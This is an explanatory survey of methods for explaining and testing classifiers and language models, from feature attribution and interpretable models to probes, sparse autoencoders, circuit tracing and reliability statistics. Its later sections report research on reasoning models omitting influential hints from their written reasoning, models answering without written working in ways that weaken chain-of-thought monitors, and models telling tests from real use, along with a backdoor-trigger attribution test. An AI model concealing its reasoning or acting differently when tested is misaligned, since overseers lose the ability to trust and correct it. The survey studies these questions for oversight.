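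In another of their tests, Lee and colleagues trained a language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger word, then measured the share of attribution each method placed on that word. Deleting one word at a time and watching the output scored 1.00. The slower Shapley method scored 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. These scores come from a version of the model that responded to the trigger very reliably. With a less reliable version, no method scored above 0.08.

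Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, used trained classifiers and found the true importance of each part of an input by changing it. For silhouettes of birds, they removed a wing or a beak and recorded how far the score fell. They turned the outlines of the birds into time series for a second test, and used tables with three variables for a third. The results below are for a measure of overlap with the true importance, where 1 is perfect:

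| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |

No method did well throughout. Gradients reached 0.98 on tables, but largely because of how the researchers measured importance there. They lowered a variable by a hundredth of its range and recorded the change in the classifier's score, which is almost exactly what a gradient calculates. Removing one part at a time can also miss important parts. In the "either" classifier, it would give both signs an importance of zero, although the diagnosis depends only on them.

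Faithfulness scores on ordinary data need to be compared with the scores of random attributions. In one test in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026), LIME and SHAP both scored 0.79 for faithfulness, while random attributions scored 0.58. Scores also vary with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to groups of models that were about equally accurate. It measured faithfulness as a rank correlation, for which random attributions score about 0. SHAP averaged 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on Californian house prices, but they averaged 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality.

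*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that explanations tended to be less faithful for cases where the models' consensus was wrong, especially with LIME. This is worrying for operators who hope to catch a classifier's mistakes by reading its explanations, because those are the cases where they need the explanations to be faithful.

### Which test of faithfulness?

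Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a 2026 review that counted more than 400 measures for evaluating explanations. Two of the best known apply to explanations that attribute an output to a few inputs. Sufficiency measures how well the score is preserved when only those inputs are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when they are removed. Suppose an explanation names only sign A. For the "either" classifier, it has perfect sufficiency because A is enough for the diagnosis, but no comprehensiveness because B is still enough when A is removed. For the "both" classifier, it has no sufficiency because A is not enough alone, but perfect comprehensiveness because removing A removes the diagnosis.

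Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these measures can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Each can also conflict with infidelity, which compares the score changes that an attribution predicts with those that occur. A tester who "removes" part of an image has to replace it with something, such as black, a blur or noise, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods is highly sensitive to that choice. Another measure checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between two scores. Complete methods pass this check automatically, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, so they would pass it for both of the loan models above, including the one that penalizes a raise.

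Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation must be faithful about, so people have to decide this for each use. They apply this to American lenders, who must by law tell refused applicants the principal reasons. One bank has proposed choosing the reasons with the highest average Shapley attribution. Shanklin and colleagues found that the legal setting justifies some of the choices in this procedure but leaves others unresolved. An applicant who reads "too much debt" will probably assume that paying some off would help. If that is how people use the notice, the bank should check that assumption by lowering the debt and running the model again, whatever the Shapley values are.

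This freedom of choice is open to abuse, since people who control a classifier or its explanation method can manipulate the explanations it gives.

### Using a readable model instead

Rudin, a computer scientist who has built models for hospitals, courts and power companies, thinks high-stakes decisions should not rely on post-hoc explanations. Her main argument is that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and nobody knows which ones. She recommends interpretable models, which need no separate explanation.

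This argument works well against a surrogate like TREPAN's tree, which is supposed to stand in for the whole network, but less well against a modest claim about one case. "With $1,000 less debt you would have qualified" can be exactly true of a network that nobody understands. Rudin replies that such statements are not enough for serious decisions, partly because they ignore facts outside the database. A judge who knows that a crime was much worse than the charge suggests can't tell how much to adjust a score without knowing what went into it. Rudin also claims that if people cannot trust the explanation, they cannot trust the model. That does not follow, since a good record is also a reason to trust a model.

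The practical force of her proposal depends on how much accuracy an interpretable model loses. Rudin says that there is often no significant loss when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age or income. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy by much more than that. For predicting arrests, she offers this complete model:

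- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If each entry had a 1 percent chance of being mistyped, nearly three in four questionnaires would contain a mistake. The comparison counts against COMPAS but is weaker evidence against opaque models in general, because, according to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Her report that interpretable models and standard machine-learning methods are about equally accurate at predicting repeat offences is more relevant to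 opaque models in general.

TREPAN's results seem to point the other way, since the C4.5 trees were 3 to 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks. Rudin blames the way such programs work. They choose one question at a time and never reconsider the tree as a whole. The program behind the three rules, CORELS, instead searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

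With λ at 0.01, for example, CORELS adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1 percent of the cases. The search is hard in theory, but for the Florida data CORELS found the best possible list, and a proof that it was the best, in under a minute. The extracted trees support Rudin to some extent. Their accuracy was within 1.4 to 3 points of the networks', so fairly accurate small trees existed for all four tasks, though C4.5 had failed to find them. But someone had to train a network first, and the remaining gap in accuracy could matter to a heart patient.

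Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought large gains in computer vision, though she thinks some interpretability is possible there without losing accuracy. Her policy proposals are therefore careful. One would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. In *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, Guillaud (2026) summarises a similar case for legislation by the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who says interest is lacking because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they can apply in their head.

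Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with Rudin's criticisms but thinks language models have made her solution outdated, since "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." A model with a few rules cannot read a benefit claimant's letter. He proposes that a language model turn the letter into values for a fixed list of variables, such as income and residency, and that a Bayesian network then calculate whether the claimant is eligible. Officials could inspect the network, which is a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them, and claimants could challenge it.

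Leonelli admits that translating the letter into variables is an unsolved problem. If the language model misreads the claimant's employment status, the Bayesian network may flag a contradiction with her other answers, but a mistake consistent with those answers would produce a wrong decision that is clear and well documented. His proposal is still closer to Rudin's than it first appears, because it uses the opaque model only for the one step that needs it and a readable model for the rest. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, which is to build interpretability into the language model itself.

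### When a true explanation misleads about the world

Even a perfect explanation of a classifier describes only the classifier. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine what scientists can infer when a model predicts well and an explanation describes it correctly. They use three cases to argue that scientists still need other evidence to conclude that the variables the model uses are the ones that produce the outcome, though many would draw that conclusion without it.

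In the simplest example, researchers trained networks to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays outside their training data, and saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the edges of the image and on the markers that label a patient's left and right side. The maps were correct, since swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. But the markers were informative only because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance on X-rays from new hospitals. The maps highlighted the markers in the same way as cloudy patches in the lungs, so it took someone who knew about X-rays to see that the markers were a shortcut and the patches were a symptom.

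Testing could expose that shortcut because it failed at the new hospitals. Oh and Jin next consider a shortcut that works wherever anyone can test. Suppose that at every hospital, sick patients lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones for the X-ray. A network that detects the position and one that detects the disease will then give the same answers on every available image, and collecting more such images won't distinguish them. An image of a single sick patient lying like a healthy person would. Researchers would have to create or find such a case deliberately, by editing an image or looking for a ward that positions everyone alike, and they must already suspect that position matters to do so.

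In the last case, the model uses no shortcut and is right about every possible input. It may still reach its answers by a different process from the one in nature, just as two networks can compute the same function in different ways. A faithful explanation would then describe the model's process, and a scientist who took it for the natural one would be wrong. She could not detect the mistake from the model's accuracy or the explanation's faithfulness. Oh and Jin think explanations can still help science by suggesting hypotheses, which researchers can then check against existing theory or by experiment.

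Oh and Jin acknowledge that the argument does not undermine the use of a classifier for prediction. A doctor who needs only a diagnosis can rely on a classifier with a good record on patients like hers. The argument matters when she treats the variables in an explanation as causes. Interpretable models have the same limitation, although Oh and Jin discuss only opaque ones. Anyone can see that Rudin's rules use age and prior offences, but the rules do not show why young men are arrested more often or what would prevent it.

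## Looking for meaning inside trained networks

Methods that only compare inputs with outputs cannot distinguish two networks that give the same answers but compute them differently. To tell such networks apart, researchers have to measure activations, the numbers that a network's units pass on while it processes an input. Unlike the parameters, activations change with each input. Most recent work of this kind studies language models. These are unusual classifiers, in which the input is a text and the classes are the many thousands of words and word fragments that could come next.

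### Present or used

A probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that researchers train on a network's activations instead of the original input. To test whether a loan network represents home ownership, they could run it on 5,000 applicants, record the activations of one layer, and fit a weighted sum that separates owners from tenants. If the probe sorts new applicants correctly, the information is present in that layer. Probing shows only that a property is "decodable from hidden states", in the words of *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026).

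A network may not use a property even if a probe can read it. Suppose the score depends only on unit 1, which holds income, while unit 2 holds home ownership but is idle, like the surplus units that Theiss and colleagues studied. A probe could still read home ownership from unit 2.

To show that the network uses ownership, a researcher has to change the activations so that they represent a tenant instead of an owner, let the rest of the network run, and see whether the score moves. This test can mislead because owners tend to earn more. If unit 2 is noisy, the probe will put some weight on unit 1 as well. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction then changes the represented income too, and the researcher wrongly attributes income's effect to ownership. A more convincing experiment would check that a second probe still reads the same income after the edit, and that an edit of the same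 size in a random direction moves the score much less.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses this idea to define a faithful attribution as one whose scores predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance. The definition also requires that training covered such altered states and that edits to a concept stay within the range of values that occurs in practice. Without these conditions, an experimenter might only learn how the network reacts to activations that no real applicant could produce.

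### A probe for harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether probes can detect when a message to a chatbot asks for help in doing harm. Wording alone is a poor guide, because a message can quote a dangerous request and only ask how many words the request contains.

The message goes into Gemma 2, a chat model with 9 billion parameters. At layer 20, the researchers record the activations at the marker that ends the user's message. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and calls the message harmful if the total passes a threshold. (Taking the highest value over the whole message worked about equally well.)

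The researchers trained the probe on 4,046 labelled messages, then tested it on 3,850 others, which came from different collections and included disguises absent from the training set. They measured how often a randomly chosen harmful message scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The rate was 1.0 on the training messages and more than 0.999 on the new ones.

This is strong evidence that the information is present in layer 20 and easy to extract, but it does not show that Gemma's own replies depend on the same activations. Someone trying to explain why Gemma refused a request needs to know whether they do, but someone who only wants to filter messages doesn't.

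### Features nobody asked for

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for and had labelled examples of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a sum of features from a much longer list, with nearly all of them at zero for any one input. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, turned the 2,304 activations in a layer of a smaller Gemma model into 73,728 features, with a target of 80 to 320 active at a time. In its standard form, training minimises

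reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The example of three features in two units shows what the second term is for. Activations of −0.5 and 0.87 could mean feature B at strength 1, or A at 1, B at 2 and C at 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The strengths add up to 1 in the first reading and 4 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the first.

The features come without names, so researchers label each one by asking a language model to describe what is common to the texts on which it is most active. They can score the label by checking how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature will be active. A high score means that the label fits the feature's activity, which is again evidence that the information is present in the network. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers have to switch the feature off, or replace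 it with another, and see whether the network's output changes in the way they would expect from the label.

Smith and colleagues expected autoencoders to help detect harmful messages, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn shortcuts like the side markers on the X-rays. But the best single feature could not fit even the training set. A probe using about 20 features could, and it did well on new messages of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar ones. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder also seemed to lose relevant information, since plain probes scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar messages when they were given its reconstruction of the activations. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

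The autoencoder's one clear success was exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless messages responded to question marks. The harmless collection contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team cleaned the data before training the final probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the plain probe's success. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could expose such flaws too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the same group recalls that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method to compare them with.

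### Meaning in random networks

A more basic worry is that the usual scores may be high regardless of what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. The random copies cannot predict text, yet in many settings, especially with the larger models, their features got label scores similar to those of the trained models. When the researchers replaced the consistent codes for words with noise, the scores fell to about the level of chance.

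The labels for the random networks can be correct, because a random network still passes on some information about which word it received. A feature can therefore respond reliably to "bank" even if the network has learned nothing. Features from the random copies tended to respond to only one or a few words, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety. The average label score does not capture this difference, so a good label does not assure an operator that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

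Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce most of the variation in a network's activations while missing most of the features it is supposed to find.

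On real language models nobody knows the true features, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to random starting points:

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoders | Restricted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels fit | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a known concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
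| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters most because editing is an intervention and should have been the hardest test to pass without real features. The mildest restriction does allow some learning, since each feature's direction can turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. Even so, a successful edit is weak evidence that a feature is real until someone has shown that a nearly random feature would have done worse.

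### From Dallas to Austin

Circuit tracing tries to show how one feature leads to another in producing a single output, which neither a probe nor an autoencoder does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They first trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million sparse features in place of the original units. For each prompt, they then drew a graph of the active features, with arrows showing the influence of one on another. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives an arrow's strength as the source feature's activation multiplied by its effective weight on the target. For example, if the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its effective weight on "say Austin" is 0.5, the arrow's strength is 2.

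One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence or identified the state first. After the researchers removed the weak arrows and grouped similar features by hand, the graph showed "Dallas" leading to "Texas", and "capital" leading to "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both led to "say Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut around the intermediate steps.

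This graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers settled their labels and groups and then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce words that were not capitals. In the most telling test, they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

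That is good evidence that the model uses the Texas features. If they had been present but unused, replacing them with another state's features would not have changed the answer, let alone to that state's capital. Some agreement between graph and model is less informative, because the technique holds the model's earlier layers at their altered values, which guarantees some of the predicted effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the final answer. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, likewise tests its graphs by switching features off in the original model, because a graph can be internally consistent and still be wrong about how the model behaves.

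Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure reflects their own judgment and does not measure accuracy. They add that the published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Part of the computation falls into "error nodes", which stand for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. The graphs also copy the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining why those patterns arose. The Dallas graph therefore shows that a Texas step contributed to the answer, but it does not fully explain the answer.

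Until recently, a person also had to work out by hand what each feature in a trace was for. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automated this step. Its program groups features by what affects them and what they affect, and a language model then writes and scores a description of each group. The program recovered interpretable circuits on tasks that people had already analysed. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it also found groups of features responsible for a piece of harmful advice, and the researchers could steer the model by changing them.

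### Activations turned into sentences

The most readable results of 2026 come from a method that uses written descriptions instead of lists of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One receives the activations at a single word and describes them in writing, and the other reconstructs the activations from that description alone. Training rewards better reconstruction, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activations. The trained systems account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

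Anthropic used the method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, well before any Russian appeared, the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Finding those examples independently supported the descriptions and gave developers something they could act on.

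To test whether Claude used the information found in its activations, the researchers returned to a poem from the circuit-tracing work. After a first line ending in "grab it", Claude's activations already pointed to "rabbit" as the next rhyme. The researchers edited the description of those activations, replacing rabbits with mice and carrots with cheese. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention worked only about half the time.

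The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, one might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that a claim is more reliable when it recurs over neighbouring words. They also report that the descriptions become more informative with training, but *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that the rate of false claims does not fall. The figure of 60 to 80 percent alone cannot show that the descriptions capture most of the true features, since Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders accounted for 71 percent while missing most of them. Natural-language descriptions may do better.

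Another objection is that the describing model might guess the text near the word and paraphrase it, without revealing anything the network had computed. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence against this. The researchers further trained three copies of one model, each to conceal a different secret word, and gave all three the same text. The descriptions differed between copies, which paraphrase cannot explain. This shows that the descriptions can carry information from inside a model, but not that any particular sentence in them is true.

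### Reasons the model writes itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An official who uses one to sort benefit claims can read the stated reasons for each verdict without special tools. But those reasons are part of the model's output, and they may leave out what produced the verdict.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer. A full account of those answers would have to mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

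At such rates, the official learns little from the absence of a bad reason. Suppose an irrelevant remark in the file changes 100 of every 1,000 verdicts, and the written reasons mention it in 25 of those. The remark also changed 75 of the 975 verdicts whose reasons don't mention it, or 7.7 percent. Finding no mention of the remark therefore lowers the risk that it changed the verdict only from 10 percent to 7.7 percent. But if the reasons do mention it, she has good grounds to look again.

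Other evidence is more favourable to written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that monitors detect misbehaviour better when they can see a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually more revealing. If a model cannot solve a hard problem without writing down intermediate steps, those steps must also contribute to the answer. Researchers can test this as they would test an internal feature, by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

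That argument applies to fewer tasks as models do more without writing out their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people follow what a model is doing are weakening, some faster than they had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives the institute's figures for mathematics. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

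Those times measure the difficulty of mathematics problems and may not apply to benefit claims. Still, many of the judgements that operators ask a model for would take a person less than 40 minutes. If the model can make such a judgement without writing out any reasoning, the reasons it does write may not have contributed to the judgement. The institute also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. It gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

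Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, OpenAI's research on models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra also points to model design, training methods, and the wish to save computing power. The magazine adds that a fairly small model that writes at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The small model is easier to check but uses more computing power, so an organisation may be able to get more informative reasoning by paying for longer answers.

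### What an operator could use today

Probes, autoencoders and traces all require access to a model's activations, which an official who uses the model through a website does not have. Her supplier does, and could add a probe with little extra computation, since it is only one more weighted sum. She might then see a warning beside the verdict, such as "this letter resembles ones the system has misread". The warning would come from a second classifier, and its value would depend on how often such warnings had been right on letters like hers. The near-perfect scores for harmful messages do not show how reliable warnings would be on another task.

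Sparse autoencoders and traces are currently more useful to developers than to operators. Developers can look into a suspicious feature in the training data and discard it if they find nothing. An operator who must decide a case within hours cannot do that, and she would also need someone to tell her whether her case is among the roughly one in four where a trace is likely to be informative.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes an attempt to make such analyses easier to read. ELIA writes plain-language explanations of traces and feature attributions and automatically checks the statements in them. In one set of attribution explanations, 59 of 68 statements passed, and all the statements about traces passed on the test prompts. But the trace check compares the explanation with the graph, so an accurate description of a misleading graph would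 also pass. The researchers found that intervening on features in the graph changed the model's output much more than intervening on random features, which supports the graphs but not each sentence about them.

Written reasons are the only kind of explanation here that the official already has. She can check each one against the file. If one reason given is that the claimant has a second income, and the file has no record of it, she has found a mistake without knowing anything about the network's activations.

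## What testing outputs can and cannot establish

An official who cannot see a model's activations and doubts its written explanations can still count how often its verdicts turn out to be right. This is output-only evaluation, which judges a system by its answers to test cases, regardless of how it produces them. The method is the same for a neural network, a fuzzy system or an evolved circuit, and simple statistics show how strong a conclusion a given number of tests can support.

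### The rule of three

Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 3,000 scans that show a large tumour, and it misses none of them. The true rate of misses may still be above zero, since a classifier that misses 1 in 10,000 would pass this test about three times in four. If the classifier errs with probability *p* on each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

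(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. The 3,000 clean tests therefore support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. To support a rate below 1 in a million, the hospital would need about 3 million clean tests.

The 95 percent describes the test procedure. If the true error rate were above the bound, a run with no errors would happen less than one time in twenty. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two errors raise it to about 6.3/*n*. The bound applies only to the average error rate over all the cases. If 60 of the 3,000 scans came from children, the run supports only a bound of 5 percent for children.

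### Reliability too high to test

In 1993 two pairs of researchers applied this kind of arithmetic to software that controls aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once every 10 billion hours. To see one failure, testers would have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

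The requirement is less extravagant than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They also worked out what a clean run implies about the future. For an observer with no earlier opinion about the system, the chance that it survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

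*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is 50 percent, and the chance that it will run another 9,000 is 10 percent. Greater confidence requires other evidence. For example, an engineer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running a million more without a failure must essentially have believed that before the test began.

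Engineers have tried several ways around this. One is to rely on a development method that has always worked. But after nine successes in nine projects, by the same reasoning, the chance of a tenth is only 10/11, or 91 percent. Another is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent as testers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, the last bug they needed to find would take 340,000 years to appear. Every repair can also introduce a new fault, so a clean run before the repair is weaker evidence about the program after it. This is a serious problem for classifiers, because retraining can change every parameter at once.

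A third idea is to let three separately written programs vote. If each fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption of independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, another is more likely to fail too. A hospital that takes the majority vote of three networks trained on the same scans should also expect more shared failures than if the networks failed independently.

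Most classifiers are easier to test than flight controls in one respect, which is that they act less often. Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for their one-in-a-billion requirement if each test takes a tenth of a second:

| How often the system must act | Expected testing time to see one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
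| Once a day | 16 months |
| Once a month | 16 days |

Computing time is therefore no obstacle for a classifier that sees one patient a day, but those 16 months of testing would require roughly 400 million cases with known correct answers. Few operators need such high reliability. Knowing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 would already be useful to a doctor, and a large hospital could collect 3,000 confirmed diagnoses to test for it.

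In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that other writers credit them with a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They set no such limit, because it depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. They add that faster computers have made much longer tests feasible, so the main doubt is now more often whether testers can recognise a correct answer.

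### What the count assumes

The rule of three assumes that the test cases come from the same mix as the cases the system handles in use, that the labels are correct, and that the system behaves the same way in testing and in use. These assumptions can fail even in well-funded work. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that the expensive analyses behind claims of extremely rare accidents are often wrong for reasons other than dishonesty.

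A hospital can easily test on the wrong mix of cases without noticing. If it tests only on patients whose diagnosis a biopsy confirmed, it leaves out everyone whose scan looked too harmless for a biopsy. Ten scans of one patient are also not ten independent tests. Littlewood and Strigini say that a program has a reliability only in a particular environment. The evolved tone detector, for example, worked at 31 °C but faltered at 43 °C.

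Wrong labels limit how accurately a test can measure a classifier's error rate. If radiologists mislabel one scan in 200, even a perfect classifier will appear to err on 0.5 percent of cases. The hospital can recheck every scan on which the classifier and the label disagree, but it will miss the scans on which both are wrong. There may be many of these if the classifier learned from the same radiologists.

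As for behaving the same way in both settings, some recent language models can tell a test from real use.

### Equal on the test, different elsewhere

A test drawn from the same source as the training data also cannot distinguish between models that differ only on other inputs. The two networks for the pair of valves were a small example, since they agreed on all four training cases but disagreed when both valves were half open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in full-sized systems. They trained a network many times on the same data, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. After checking that all the copies did equally well on ordinary test cases, they gave the copies stress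 tests, which are inputs altered or chosen to probe a particular weakness.

The table gives the average accuracy of 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of a larger one, BiT. The standard deviation, in brackets, measures how far a typical copy is from the average, in percentage points:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
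| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

All the copies did worse on the stress tests, as expected from earlier research. The new finding was how much the copies differed from one another. Accuracy varied across copies of ResNet-50 more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on the ordinary test did not detectably predict its score on the altered images. Two ResNet-50 copies typically disagreed on 16 percent of the ordinary photographs and 51 percent of the objects in unusual settings.

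Medical classifiers showed the problem too, though less dramatically. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test. The probabilities from two of the copies were about equally accurate for the four familiar cameras, but clearly differed in accuracy for the new one. The evidence is weaker for ten copies of a skin-disease classifier. Their accuracy varied more for some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of that, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

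Readable models can have this problem too. The same team built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes, each using different variants to represent groups of closely correlated ones. The models were trained on data from British people and performed about equally well on that group. Their performance varied widely on people of other backgrounds, and a model's rank in one group was a poor guide to its rank in the other.

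A standard model of epidemics shows why more data of the same kind may not help. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose the early figures show growth of 0.25 a day. They fit β = 1.25 with *D* = 1 and β = 0.3 with *D* = 20 equally well. But the first pair implies that about 2 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies 53 percent. More precise counts from those early weeks would give a better estimate of the growth rate but would hardly help distinguish the two pairs. Doctors could distinguish them by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

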